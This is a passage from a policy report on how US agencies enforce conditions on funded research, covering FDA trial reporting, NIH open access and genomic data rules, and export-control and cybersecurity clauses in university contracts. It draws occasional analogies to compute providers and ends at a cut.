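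In 2026 the FDA found a similar rate in a larger group of trials: 29.6 percent of eligible trials, including those run by companies, had no results submitted. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. An FDA spokesperson described the messages as "targeted outreach designed to promote voluntary compliance", according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*.

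The FDA has seldom gone beyond a first warning. It normally sends a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance. If the recipient doesn't correct the problem within 30 days of the formal notice, the agency can seek a fine, according to FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page. By spring 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 but only eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. At most eight recipients could therefore have faced a fine. The FDA sent the first formal notice in 2021, fourteen years after Congress passed the law.

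Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, the campaign group that also criticised the review of Harvard's patents, petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and fine people who failed to report. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to impose the fines, citing its discretion.

The contrast with papers suggests that a small, almost automatic penalty can improve compliance more than a large one that an official must decide to impose. But the two duties also differ in other ways. Posting trial results almost certainly takes longer than ten minutes, and no journal will do it for the scientist. Some trials have disappointing results that a company would rather not publicise. A trial may also finish near the end of its grant, when NIH has no continuation award left to hold. NIH could still have refused new grants to people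 with overdue results, and the audit mainly criticised it for not doing so.

### No embargo since July 2025

NIH's requirement became stricter in 2025. The White House science office had told agencies in August 2022 to end the 12-month embargo. NIH issued a new policy in December 2024 and planned to start it a year later, but under the Trump administration it brought the date forward to 1 July 2025. Manuscripts that journals accept on or after that date must be free to read on the day of publication (NIH, 2025). The statute still allows a 12-month delay. The stricter rule is NIH's own policy, so a future director could relax it without asking Congress.

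It is too early to judge compliance with the new rule, because GAO's figures on access stop at 2024, before it began. A high rate under the old rule may not carry over. Authors may also have to do more of the work themselves. NC State University Libraries' *National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* tells scientists that relying on a publisher's deposit process is no longer enough and that they should submit the manuscript on acceptance.

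The bigger change is that authors may have to pay to make their papers free to read. Under the embargo, a journal could sell subscriptions to people who didn't want to wait a year, and the author paid nothing for public access. Almost all the commercial publishers GAO interviewed said that without an embargo they would offer federally funded authors only options with a publication charge. In 2024 the average charge was about $3,025 in journals where every article is free to read, and $4,072 for making one article free in a subscription journal. NIH and the other agencies let scientists pay reasonable charges from their grants.

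GAO estimated that nine agencies, including NIH, spent about $295 million on these charges in 2024, when 46 percent of the papers they funded appeared under a pay-to-publish model. If every paper had carried a charge, the total would have been between $607 million and $715 million. GAO projected between $582 million and $937 million a year for 2026 to 2030, in 2024 dollars. It lacked the data to account for the discounts and waivers that universities often negotiate, so the true cost could be lower.

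SPARC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for open access, objected that GAO had confused public access with paying to publish. It argued that the government must ensure taxpayers can read the research but has no duty to protect publishers' business model. SPARC is right about the rule, because NIH asks only for a manuscript and charges nothing to accept it. GAO's answer is that scientists need peer review, which journals organise. If a journal requires a fee to publish a paper, its author can't easily deposit a peer-reviewed manuscript for free. Two of the publishers GAO interviewed said they could keep selling subscriptions while offering immediate free access, but one of them doubted that this would last if larger publishers did the same.

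The extra spending would have some benefit, since NIH-funded papers that were free to read received 37 percent more citations than paywalled ones, after GAO adjusted for differences between fields. Some of that gap may exist because authors are more willing to pay to make their best work free to read.

Of the nine agencies, only NIH had begun to plan for the cost. In July 2025 it asked for comments on several limits, including a ban on using grants for publication charges, a cap of $2,000 per paper, and a cap of 0.8 percent of the award. It received more than 900 comments and, as of December 2025, aimed to settle the policy during 2026. A $2,000 cap would leave an author about $1,000 short of the average charge even in the cheaper kind of journal. The author would have to find the difference elsewhere, persuade the publisher to accept less, or choose another journal. Complying with the access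 rule, which used to take ten minutes and cost nothing, could therefore become much harder.

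## Conditions on depositing and using genomic data

NIH also expects the scientists it funds to share their data, which usually takes more work than depositing a manuscript. Scientists who produce large genomic datasets with NIH money must deposit them in an approved database. Because genomic data can put participants' privacy at risk, scientists who want to use data about individual people must apply for it and sign an agreement. NIH releases this controlled-access data only to approved users, for approved purposes.

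NIH has enforced the condition on using genomic data much more visibly than the one on depositing it. It has repeatedly suspended researchers for misusing data, but its case-by-case list of violations up to 2018 includes no scientist who failed to deposit data.

### The duty to deposit

Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, scientists in the Human Genome Project put their DNA sequences on the web for immediate use by other researchers, as *Data sharing policy design for consortia* recounts. The Fort Lauderdale Agreement of 2003 and the Toronto Statement of 2009 repeated the commitment to rapid release. Rapid release was fairly easy for scientists to accept in a project meant to create a common resource.

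Genome-wide association studies compare many people's DNA at points across the genome to find variants linked to a disease or trait. They were a harder case because the data combine genetic and medical information about individuals, and the scientists who collected them usually hope to publish from them first. In 2007 NIH issued a policy telling the scientists it funded to deposit such data in dbGaP, its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. In return, according to *Codifying Collegiality*, they got 12 months in which only they and their collaborators could publish work based on the data.

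The policy took effect in January 2008 and met some resistance. *Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk*, a 2010 critique, argued that it could seriously burden researchers, especially those subject to it only because a collaborator had NIH money. In *Ethical and practical challenges of sharing data from genome-wide association studies*, a consortium that links DNA samples to medical records called compliance one of its major challenges.

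NIH (2014) extended the duty, starting in 2015, to all kinds of large-scale genomic data. A broader policy, in force since January 2023, requires nearly all applicants whose projects will produce scientific data to submit a plan for sharing them. Scientists can ask for an exception. NIH's *Implementation of GDS in the IRP* (2026), guidance for the agency's own laboratories, tells scientists who can't share data to explain this in the plan, for example if participants didn't consent. A missing dataset is therefore not always a breach, so compliance is hard to measure.

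### How much data scientists shared

Many scientists who ran genome-wide association studies released only a small part of their results, although these should be easy to share. For each point on the genome, the core result is an effect size, a standard error and a *p* value, as *Is useful research data usually shared?* explains. *Temporal Trends in Results Availability from Genome-Wide Association Studies* sorted 643 papers into five categories by how many results their authors made available, including results that other scientists had to apply for. Five papers had none available, 494 (77 percent) were in the next two categories, and only 95 (15 percent) were in the highest.

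The study covered published papers in general, so it measures the field's habits more than compliance with NIH's policy. It also found that seven studies had made individual genotypes freely available at some point, but two of those datasets had apparently disappeared since. Another study displayed its genotypes on a website that made bulk downloads slow.

Scientists report higher compliance when asked about their own behavior. In the survey reported in *Codifying Collegiality*, 90 percent said they always deposited data in an outside repository when a journal required it. People tend to overstate their own compliance, but the figure is plausible because a journal can refuse to publish a paper until the author has deposited the data.

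NIH also has some power over depositors. Compliance with the genomic data policy is a term of the award, according to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), and NIH officials check annual progress reports against a list of questions about data sharing. Yet all seven deposit cases in NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) concern data that was deposited improperly, rather than data that researchers failed to deposit. In one, a scientist submitted data from 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing, and 64 users downloaded the dataset before NIH removed those people's data. NIH may have pursued missing data informally, but the summary doesn't mention it.

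One likely reason is that a missing dataset is harder to spot than a missing paper. A paper has a title and a publication date, so NIH's software can check whether the archive holds a copy. To find a missing dataset, an official has to work out what data the project produced and compare that with the scientist's plan.

NIH made this comparison easier in 2026. After its institutes had evaluated more than 1,100 plans and found many too long, NIH (2026) introduced a short form of mostly yes-or-no questions, partly "to aid compliance monitoring". Scientists state on the form whether they will deposit all large-scale human genomic data on schedule. Since 1 October, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) has also required them to describe their progress on data sharing in the annual progress report. NIH already delays continuation awards when that report lists a missing paper, but the new rule includes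 no automatic hold for missing data.

Other changes loosened the duty. Scientists no longer need NIH's approval before they change a plan, so they can postpone sharing and tell NIH afterwards. NIH also stopped requiring plans for K awards, its career development grants, on 5 October, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's page for tracking policy changes.

NIH has proposed a clearer definition of who must deposit genomic data. The draft (Federal Register, 2025) would cover human genomic data from 100 or more people, a threshold that would at least be easy to check. Scientists would have to make the data available within six months of generating them.

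### How a researcher gets access

NIH's database dbGaP lets a researcher use controlled-access data in the following steps.

1. The researcher chooses a dataset. Public pages describe each study, and NCBI, the NIH centre that runs dbGaP, recently redesigned them, as NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026) reports. Each dataset has limits based on what its participants agreed to. Some datasets are open to any kind of research, others only to research on a particular disease or by non-profit organisations.
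2. The researcher writes a statement of the planned research. The request also names a senior IT official who has the authority to make users follow the security rules.
3. An official with power to bind the institution signs the request as well. The researcher and the institution agree not to identify participants or pass the data to unapproved people, and to report any violation within 24 hours.
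4. One of NIH's data access committees checks whether the research fits the dataset's limits and whether it could harm a group through discrimination. The committees approved around 78 percent of requests in fiscal year 2023.
5. The researcher downloads the data, often to the institution's own computers.
6. The researcher reapplies every year and reports on progress. The committee checks whether the work has stayed within the research statement and whether unapproved people have used the data.
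7. When the project ends, the researcher files a close-out report and destroys the data.

After the download, the files are on a computer that NIH doesn't control, and the agency depends mostly on what the researcher and the institution tell it.

### Violations and suspensions

NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* gives an early count of 27 reported violations in nearly 21,000 approved requests. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* shows that by July 2018 the agency had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or 0.1 percent. NIH told GAO of another 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024.

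A *New York Times* investigation, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), reports at least 63 violations since 2007, compared with more than 92,000 approved requests. NIH's two counts add up to 78. The investigation probably left out ten failures to cite the database and five violations concerning the publication embargo, which would account for the difference of 15.

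NIH's descriptions of the first 38 cases show that researchers with access were responsible for only about half of them. (The division is rough, since NIH's software contributed to at least one of the depositors' errors.)

| Who made the mistake | Cases | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists depositing data | 8 | Submitting data from someone who had withdrawn from the study | NIH had users destroy their copies, then posted a corrected version |
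| NIH's staff, committees or software | 12 | A software bug recorded a refusal as an approval | The same, plus new checks at NIH |
| Researchers with access, or their institutions | 18 | Doing research that the request didn't mention | NIH suspended access for one to six months in 14 cases |

NIH therefore imposed a real penalty in more than three-quarters of the cases where a user was at fault. Officials don't mind suspending users because the penalty is small. A suspension interrupts one researcher's work for a few months but doesn't affect the university's grants, and the researcher can apply again afterwards.

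Researchers who reported their own violations did not visibly benefit. One who reported doing unapproved research lost access for three months, as did others with the same violation. Another told NIH within 24 hours of learning that three unapproved people had downloaded data from a file-sharing site, and still lost access for six months. The rules depended on researchers reporting themselves, but these penalties gave them little incentive to do so.

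NIH seems to have become more lenient since. GAO found that it penalised researchers in only eight of the 40 later cases, with nine still under investigation in September 2024, and often imposed no penalty on those who reported a violation and quickly fixed it. The number is also low because the ten missing citations were too minor to justify a suspension.

Some of NIH's firmest responses concerned the publication embargo, when only the depositor's team was allowed to publish. In one case, a researcher published a journal paper before the embargo ended. NIH suspended the researcher's access to all dbGaP data for six months, confirmed that the downloaded copies had been destroyed and asked the researcher's institution to explain what happened. It also quickly published an editorial in the same journal about the importance of embargoes.

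Depositors got the embargo in return for sharing, and they would have had less reason to deposit promptly if rivals could publish first. That helps justify a six-month penalty, which may look harsh because NIH itself says that embargo violations don't affect the protection of participants. These violations are also unusually easy to find, because the paper is public and the depositor has a reason to complain.

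### The Pesta case

In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked NIH for data from a study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. The request described research on sex differences in brain size and cognitive ability. According to McIntire, emails from a later lawsuit show that a collaborator, John Fuerst, had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing the intelligence of racial groups, a use they expected NIH to refuse.

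NIH approved the request. In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper claiming that genes probably explained differences in intelligence between people of different ancestry. Geneticists criticised it for neglecting other explanations. Pesta had also uploaded the children's genetic data to a foreign DNA laboratory without NIH's approval.

NIH ordered Pesta to stop work the next month and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, it approved his request for data from a second study, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which covers more than 11,000 children. When McIntire asked why, NIH did not answer. In 2021 NIH suspended Pesta from its databases for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever issued, and the university fired him in 2022. Pesta denies misleading NIH and sued over the dismissal, but a federal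 judge found that the university had fired him because of his misconduct with the data, and an appeals court agreed.

The suspension came too late to stop the misuse. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed the data but couldn't rule out that Fuerst had made a copy. The group has used the children's data in at least 16 papers, and Fuerst and others continued to cite the ABCD data after the suspension.

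*Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, by the ABCD Study's scientists, calls parts of McIntire's article misleading but does not dispute the misuse. The study's page for participants, *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, confirms that the group gave NIH misleading information, but stresses that no names or addresses leaked. It adds that NIH bans people who misuse data from future access. The three-year suspension that McIntire describes would have ended in 2024, so either NIH has since extended it or the page overstates the penalty.

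### What a low count shows

NIH learned of Pesta's misuse after he published the results. Another member of the group, Emil Kirkegaard, had written that data would be useful even for analyses they never published, because they could test their beliefs in private. If they had kept all their analyses private, NIH might never have found out.

The agency finds violations through annual renewals and close-out reports, self-reports by researchers, and whistleblowers. The first two work badly against people who lie, because someone who misdescribes a project in the request can misdescribe it again in the renewal. The count therefore consists largely of honest mistakes and misuse that left a public trace. It is a minimum, and nobody can tell from it how many violations went undetected.

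Even the percentage is uncertain. GAO reports about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 and an approval rate of around 78 percent, which implies almost 37,000 approvals in one year. That can't be reconciled with 92,000 approvals since 2007 unless the two figures count different things. GAO's figure may include annual renewals or more databases.

NIH could better estimate how common violations are by inspecting a few hundred approved users chosen at random. As of 2025, however, it checked whether users encrypted the data or locked their server rooms only when it had reason to suspect an incident. GAO concluded that NIH could be missing violations that researchers didn't report. NIH replied that it oversees too much genomic research to review everyone, which is a fair objection to universal inspections but not to a random sample.

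AMIA (2022), an association of medical informatics specialists, had already urged NIH to toughen enforcement with audits and "stringent civil and criminal penalties" for violations. Criminal penalties would probably need new legislation, and they would do little about undetected violations.

### Security rules and the bar on six countries

NIH (2025) set common standards for its controlled-access databases, which had to meet all of them from 25 February 2026. The databases must log and audit use and verify the identities of researchers and institutions. GAO has marked its recommendation on monitoring as implemented. NIH can now search its records for suspicious use, but it is too early to know how many violations it will find. If the number of known violations rises, the most likely explanation will be better detection.

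NIH also proposed in December 2025 to require controls on many more kinds of human data, including data on proteins, individual results from clinical trials and images of the head. More researchers would then need approval, and NIH would have more users to monitor.

NIH has barred institutions in some countries altogether. In fiscal year 2023, about 7 percent of requests came from countries that the US government considers a security concern, almost all of them from China, and committees approved these at about the same rate as other requests. In April 2024, NIH told the committees to reject new requests from those countries. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela lost access on 4 April 2025. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*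 reports that this also ended ongoing projects.

This was not a punishment for breaking the terms, and none of the 40 violations NIH reported to GAO involved these countries. NIH said that a few requests had raised doubts about who was really applying, and that it couldn't review some 2,500 requests a year from these countries closely enough. It also expected new security rules to force it to cut off some researchers anyway. The concern about espionage is real, since American intelligence agencies have warned that China collects genomic data. NIH also did so little checking that finding no violations is weak reassurance. Still, researchers who had kept every condition lost their access, much as a grant recipient can lose funding when an agency's priorities change.

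A ban based on location is easy to run but depends on knowing where people are. McIntire reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. The identity checks introduced since then should make that harder, and may improve security more than the ban does.

### Access that NIH can withdraw

Access to data resembles a compute allocation more closely than a patent does. A university owns its patent, whereas a researcher only has permission to use NIH's data, and that permission expires after a year. NIH can suspend the permission sooner, and it ordered Pesta to stop work about a month after his paper appeared. A public compute provider could similarly cut off a developer in the middle of a project.

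Both kinds of access also give the user something the provider can't easily take back. NIH can ask a researcher to destroy downloaded data, but it has to take the researcher's word that the data was destroyed. A developer that has copied a trained model to its own computers would keep the model after losing its compute allocation.

All of Us, an NIH programme that is collecting health and genetic data from at least a million people, avoids part of this problem by requiring researchers to analyse the data on its own cloud platform. The platform alerts staff when unauthorised people connect from abroad or someone moves a large amount of data, and the programme audits users at random. A compute provider is in a similar position, because the developer's work runs on the provider's machines.

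But the provider still has to use that position. The HHS inspector general's audit of the All of Us programme, *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, found that NIH had not ensured that the organisation running the programme's data centre limited authorised users' access as the programme's policies required. NIH had also not told that organisation about the national security concerns surrounding genomic data, which it needed to know about to choose the right protections.

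## Export-control and security clauses in research contracts

NIH controls access to its genomic data by approving each user. In engineering and the physical sciences, the government often limits access through export-control law, which applies whether or not public money pays for the work. A clause in a research contract can make that law apply to a university project that would otherwise be exempt. Universities have resisted these clauses with some success, usually by getting them reworded and sometimes by refusing the money. They have done worse with a later duty, which they accepted in their contracts, to secure the computers that hold sensitive defence information. Staff at two universities later went to court alleging that their employers had not met this duty.

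### Exports that stay in the country

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. The State Department controls military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department uses the Export Administration Regulations to control less sensitive military items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications.

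If a professor in Ohio shows controlled technical data to a Chinese doctoral student in the same laboratory, US law treats this as an export to China. This is called a "deemed export", and it can happen through a conversation, a drawing or an email. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign for this purpose. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2020), more than 1.2 million foreign students attended American universities in 2018, so without an exemption a lot of laboratory work might need licences.

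The fundamental research exclusion covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A university doesn't need a licence to let foreign students take part in such research, even if the subject has military uses.

President Reagan set a matching policy for the agencies that fund research. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, covers federally funded fundamental research at universities, colleges and laboratories. In its announcement (Reagan Library, 1985), the administration promised that the products of this research would "remain unrestricted" to the maximum extent possible. If national security requires control, the agency is supposed to classify the work. Otherwise it may impose only the restrictions that a statute provides for. National security adviser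 Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed the policy in November 2001.

Scientists were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that NSDD-189 and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. A more practical weakness is that the directive limits what agencies can put in a contract but doesn't protect a university that signs a restrictive one anyway.

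### How a clause removes the exclusion

The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, a 2004 report for two university associations, gives the example of a professor doing basic research on remote sensing for the Defense Department. The contract requires an official's approval before the professor releases any information about the project. Because the researchers can no longer publish freely, the work stops counting as fundamental research, even though the science is the same and nobody has classified it. Remote sensing is on the State Department's control list, so the university now needs a licence before a foreign student can see the technical data.

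A nationality restriction can have the same effect. Under the ITAR, government-funded research loses the exclusion if specific controls on access to its results apply, and a bar on foreign nationals is naturally read as such a control. The university then has to exclude its foreign students from the project or wait for licences, which the task force said could take from a few weeks to years.

The exclusion also covers only what the research produces. If a company lends the laboratory controlled data or software, that material stays controlled. In two cases from 2007, universities had to write plans restricting access to a project because it used ITAR-controlled software, and one also had to build special computing facilities.

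The most common restriction in defence contracts is the "7000 clause", named after the last four digits of its number in the procurement regulations. Under its 1991 wording, contractors needed written approval to release any unclassified information about the project, in any medium, and had to request it at least 45 days before release. They also had to put a similar requirement into every subcontract, so many universities received the clause from a defence company that had hired them for part of a project, rather than from the Pentagon.

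An Air Force clause went further by declaring the contract's equipment and technical data export-controlled and requiring written approval before any foreign person saw them. The request for approval had to give the person's name, country of origin and specific work. Universities in the task force's survey encountered this clause 13 times, all in subcontracts from companies rather than direct awards.

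Some clauses were confusing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced military technology, used one that required approval for every publication and then exempted papers from unclassified fundamental research. University officials had to work out which part applied, and they disagreed about whether the clause was a restriction. Another clause, in a State Department grant, required 45 days' notice before the recipient released findings that might harm the public or the agency. A federal court had held nearly identical health department wording unconstitutional in 1991, in a case brought by Stanford. The university that received the State Department's version got it changed.

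### What universities did with the clauses

The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research universities on the terms of federal funding, surveyed the same 20 universities twice. The first survey began in August 2003 and ran for about six months. The second, reported in *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), covered the second half of 2007. The table shows the second survey's results by type of clause, alongside the totals from the first.

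| Clause | Reported | Accepted as written | Reworded | Award refused | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 clause | 44 | 11 | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| Other limits on publication | 47 | 9 | 25 | 1 | 12 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 26 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Export-control clauses | 26 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Other limits on access or release | 37 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 12 |
| **All clauses, 2007** | **180** | **38** | **84** | **16** | **42** |
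| All clauses, 2003–04 | 138 | 40 | 60 | 15 | 23 |

By May 2008 the universities had resolved 138 clauses. They got 61 percent reworded, accepted 28 percent and refused the award over 12 percent. The new wording was usually a compromise. For example, some universities replaced the 7000 clause with a 30-day period in which the sponsor could comment on a paper but not block it.

Nearly all the universities had a formal policy against accepting limits on publication, yet a few accepted them. In 2007 the 7000 clause was accepted 11 times, all by three universities that had secure facilities where they could keep restricted work separate. Limits on nationality were harder to settle. Universities refused the award in a quarter of the resolved cases, partly because many forbid discrimination by citizenship in campus activities.

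The surveys don't show what share of research awards contained such a clause, because they counted clauses, and one award could contain several. They also didn't collect the total number of awards. The associations were campaigning against the clauses, although they admitted that universities may have left out some clauses they found acceptable. If so, universities accepted a larger share of the clauses than the table suggests.

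Still, the high rate of rewording suggests that many of the clauses weren't protecting anything very sensitive. If they had been, officials probably wouldn't have agreed to drop them after a few weeks of emails. About two-thirds of the 2007 clauses came with Defense Department money, and most of those reached the university through a company. A company has little reason to remove a clause for a university, since it could be blamed for a leak and gains nothing from the university's openness.

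The rise from 138 clauses to 180 came from newer kinds of restriction, such as explicit references to export controls, while limits on publication fell from 105 to 91. Restrictions had also started to appear in grants and cooperative agreements, which are meant to support the recipient's own research rather than buy something for the government.

According to AAU, the Defense Department responded in June 2008 with a memorandum to the military services and defence agencies, promising not to restrict the results of unclassified basic and applied research unless a law, regulation or executive order required it. A second memorandum followed in 2010. In 2013 the department amended the 7000 clause to exempt results from projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

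Despite these changes, university associations told GAO in 2020 that publication restrictions were becoming more common again in projects they considered fundamental research. Defense officials accepted that some of their colleagues had misread the term. The department had developed training on export controls but didn't require its staff to take it. It also planned a checklist for the programme officers who design research projects. GAO pointed out that contracting officers can add restrictions afterwards, and that only contracting officers are authorised to certify research as fundamental.

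### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

John Reece Roth was an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee who studied plasma, an electrically charged gas. He owned a minority share in Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company that his former student Daniel Sherman helped run. In May 2004 the Air Force hired the company to develop plasma devices that could help steer small military drones. *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), the Sixth Circuit's opinion in Roth's appeal, describes what happened next.

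The second phase of the contract identified several technical reports as export-controlled. Both the contract and Roth's subcontract incorporated regulations that barred foreign nationals from the project. Roth helped write the subcontract and signed it, acknowledging that the work was subject to export controls.

Roth nevertheless proposed to employ two graduate students, one American and one Chinese. Sherman objected, so they agreed that the American, Truman Bonds, would work with the controlled data at the company, while Xin Dai would work at the university without it. The separation broke down, and Dai began receiving the weekly reports. Dai also worked with the "Force Stand", a device built to test the plasma equipment. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, also had access to the device.

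When Roth proposed that Nourgostar take over from Dai, Sherman objected again. Roth asked the university for support, and an administrator referred him to its export-control officer, Robin Witherspoon. Roth told her the research was already public, but she concluded that the data was controlled, and Dai left the project. Witherspoon also warned Roth not to take anything from the second phase on a planned trip to China, and Roth promised Sherman something similar.

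In May 2006 Roth went to China with a printed weekly report, a flash drive containing project reports, and a laptop containing a proposal to DARPA. Nearly every page of the proposal carried an export-control marking. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account. The FBI and the Air Force began a joint investigation that same month, according to Kidwell's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*.

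A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and wire fraud. The judge sentenced Roth, who was 72, to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

Roth argued on appeal that the data wasn't military, because the company planned to test the devices on an ordinary commercial aircraft first. The judges replied that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. He also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the State Department's list. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. In October 2011, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Export Law Blog, *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth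 Appeal*, 2011).

The contract did not stop Roth, but it made him much easier to convict. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew he was breaking the law, and they had his signature on the subcontract and evidence that two people had warned him. A professor who had never read the terms would have been hard to convict, and there are probably many such professors, because the university normally signs for the scientist. A provider of public compute that wanted to hold individual researchers responsible would do well to have them sign the important conditions themselves.

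According to the New Mexico Consortium's compliance guide *Penalties for Non-compliance*, the government didn't officially penalize the university, and the FBI thanked it for its help. Witherspoon's warnings would have made it hard to argue that the university had ignored the rules.

### Small penalties for universities

Cases against universities themselves have had far milder outcomes. They usually concern shipments abroad rather than breaches of a research contract, so they are evidence of how the government treats universities under export law in general.

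Princeton University sent strains of an animal pathogen to research institutions overseas without a licence 37 times, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Audit Requirement Imposed on University for Unlicensed Exports*. Princeton reported itself and paid $54,000, according to *Princeton University Resolves Allegations of Export Law Violations with Administrative Settlement* (2021) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The penalty comes to about $1,460 per export. Princeton also had to complete two audits of its compliance programme, one of them by an outside consultant.

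Indiana University's fruit-fly collection shipped flies carrying part of the gene for ricin, a poison, to laboratories in 16 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Settles Alleged Export Control Violations with Indiana University* (2024) lists 42 violations, for which the maximum fine would have exceeded $15 million. The university paid no fine. The flies had never endangered public health, and the university had reported the problem and cooperated. It had to train its administrators and give two talks about its mistakes, and the bureau imposed a suspended one-year ban on certain exports. The University of Massachusetts at Lowell received a $100,000 penalty for shipping goods to a restricted organisation in Pakistan, although the goods would not have needed a licence for most destinations.

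These settlements give universities a good reason to report their own violations, unlike NIH's early suspensions of data users. Even so, few universities report any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) covers ten years of reports from academic institutions, and its categories total little more than 40 cases. At least nine involved deemed exports, four of them to Iranian nationals. The bureau attributed most of the violations to ignorance or confusion about the rules. If confusion is the usual cause, universities have probably missed many other violations, since people who misunderstand a rule are unlikely to notice when they break it.

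The government rarely checks compliance in person. State Department officials told GAO that they had visited three universities between 2015 and 2019 to review compliance, and the Commerce office that advises exporters had visited two between 2013 and 2019. GAO examined nine universities and found that seven had policies broadly in line with the departments' guidelines, but it also found gaps in risk assessment, training, internal audits and compliance manuals. Nine universities are too few to represent the sector, and GAO assessed policies and practices rather than counting violations.

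### Protecting defence information on computers

Universities in the 2007 survey encountered clauses about "sensitive but unclassified" material. In May 2008 the White House replaced that label and similar ones with a single category, controlled unclassified information, which can include technical drawings of military equipment.

A standard Defense Department clause requires contractors that hold such information to protect it. They had until the end of 2017 to implement 110 security requirements written by NIST. The requirements include limiting who can use a system, checking users' identities in more than one way and keeping a written security plan. Contractors must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours.

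At first the department largely took contractors' word that they complied. A contractor could also list the requirements it had not met and promise to meet them later. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using basic protections such as strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. From late 2020 contractors had to score their own compliance out of 110 and submit the score to the department. A low score might lose a contractor business, which gave it a reason to score itself generously.

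A former chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory sued the university under the False Claims Act. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2023 Penn State had failed to implement required security controls under 15 contracts or subcontracts involving the Defense Department and NASA. It also alleged that the university had misstated when it would fix the gaps and had not properly followed its plans for fixing them. Penn State settled in October 2024 for $1.25 million, of which the former officer received $250,000.

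Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought the other case, and the government filed its own complaint in August 2024. It alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the Air Force and DARPA had not run antivirus software on its computers until December 2021, and that Georgia Tech had tolerated this to satisfy the professor who led the laboratory. It also alleged that in December 2020 the university had submitted a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment, which didn't match any system that held the defence information. Georgia Tech's research corporation settled in September 2025 for $875,000, and the two former team members shared $201,250.

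Neither university admitted liability. Georgia Tech had argued that the project was open research, that the government had said it needed no cybersecurity restrictions, and that the case involved no protected secrets. This applies the old argument about fundamental research to cybersecurity requirements. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the argument was right or whether the security failures would have been material to the government's decision to pay.

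The settlements are modest for large research universities, but they exceed any of the export penalties above. They also depended on insiders, whom the department could not easily replace with auditors. A member of the security team knows which computers a score of 98 describes, while an outside official reading the score has no reason to doubt it. But insiders may come forward years late or not at all, and two cases are little evidence of how many other universities had similar problems.

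### Certification before the contract

The Defense Department's longer-term answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which makes a contractor show its security status before it can win the contract. Level 1 covers basic protection and relies on self-assessment. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and for much of this work an accredited outside assessor must check them every three years. Level 3 adds requirements for the most sensitive information, and government assessors check compliance. At every level, a senior official of the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies.

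The rule that puts CMMC into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025, with the following timetable.

| Phase | Start | What the department begins to require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | CMMC in all contracts it applies to |

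The second phase matters most to universities with defence laboratories, because it replaces a score they give themselves with one from an outside assessor. It began too recently for anyone to know whether outside certification makes research systems more secure. The annual affirmation remains important because the assessor sees the system only every three years and the contractor pays for the assessment. A false affirmation could lead to another False Claims Act case.

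The cost of certification falls most heavily on universities with little defence work, which must secure a system and pay an assessor for perhaps one or two projects. Some may decide not to bid. Research that scientists can freely publish should generally fall outside Level 2 because it shouldn't contain controlled information, but this again depends on officials recognising fundamental research when they fund it.

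### What the restrictions cost

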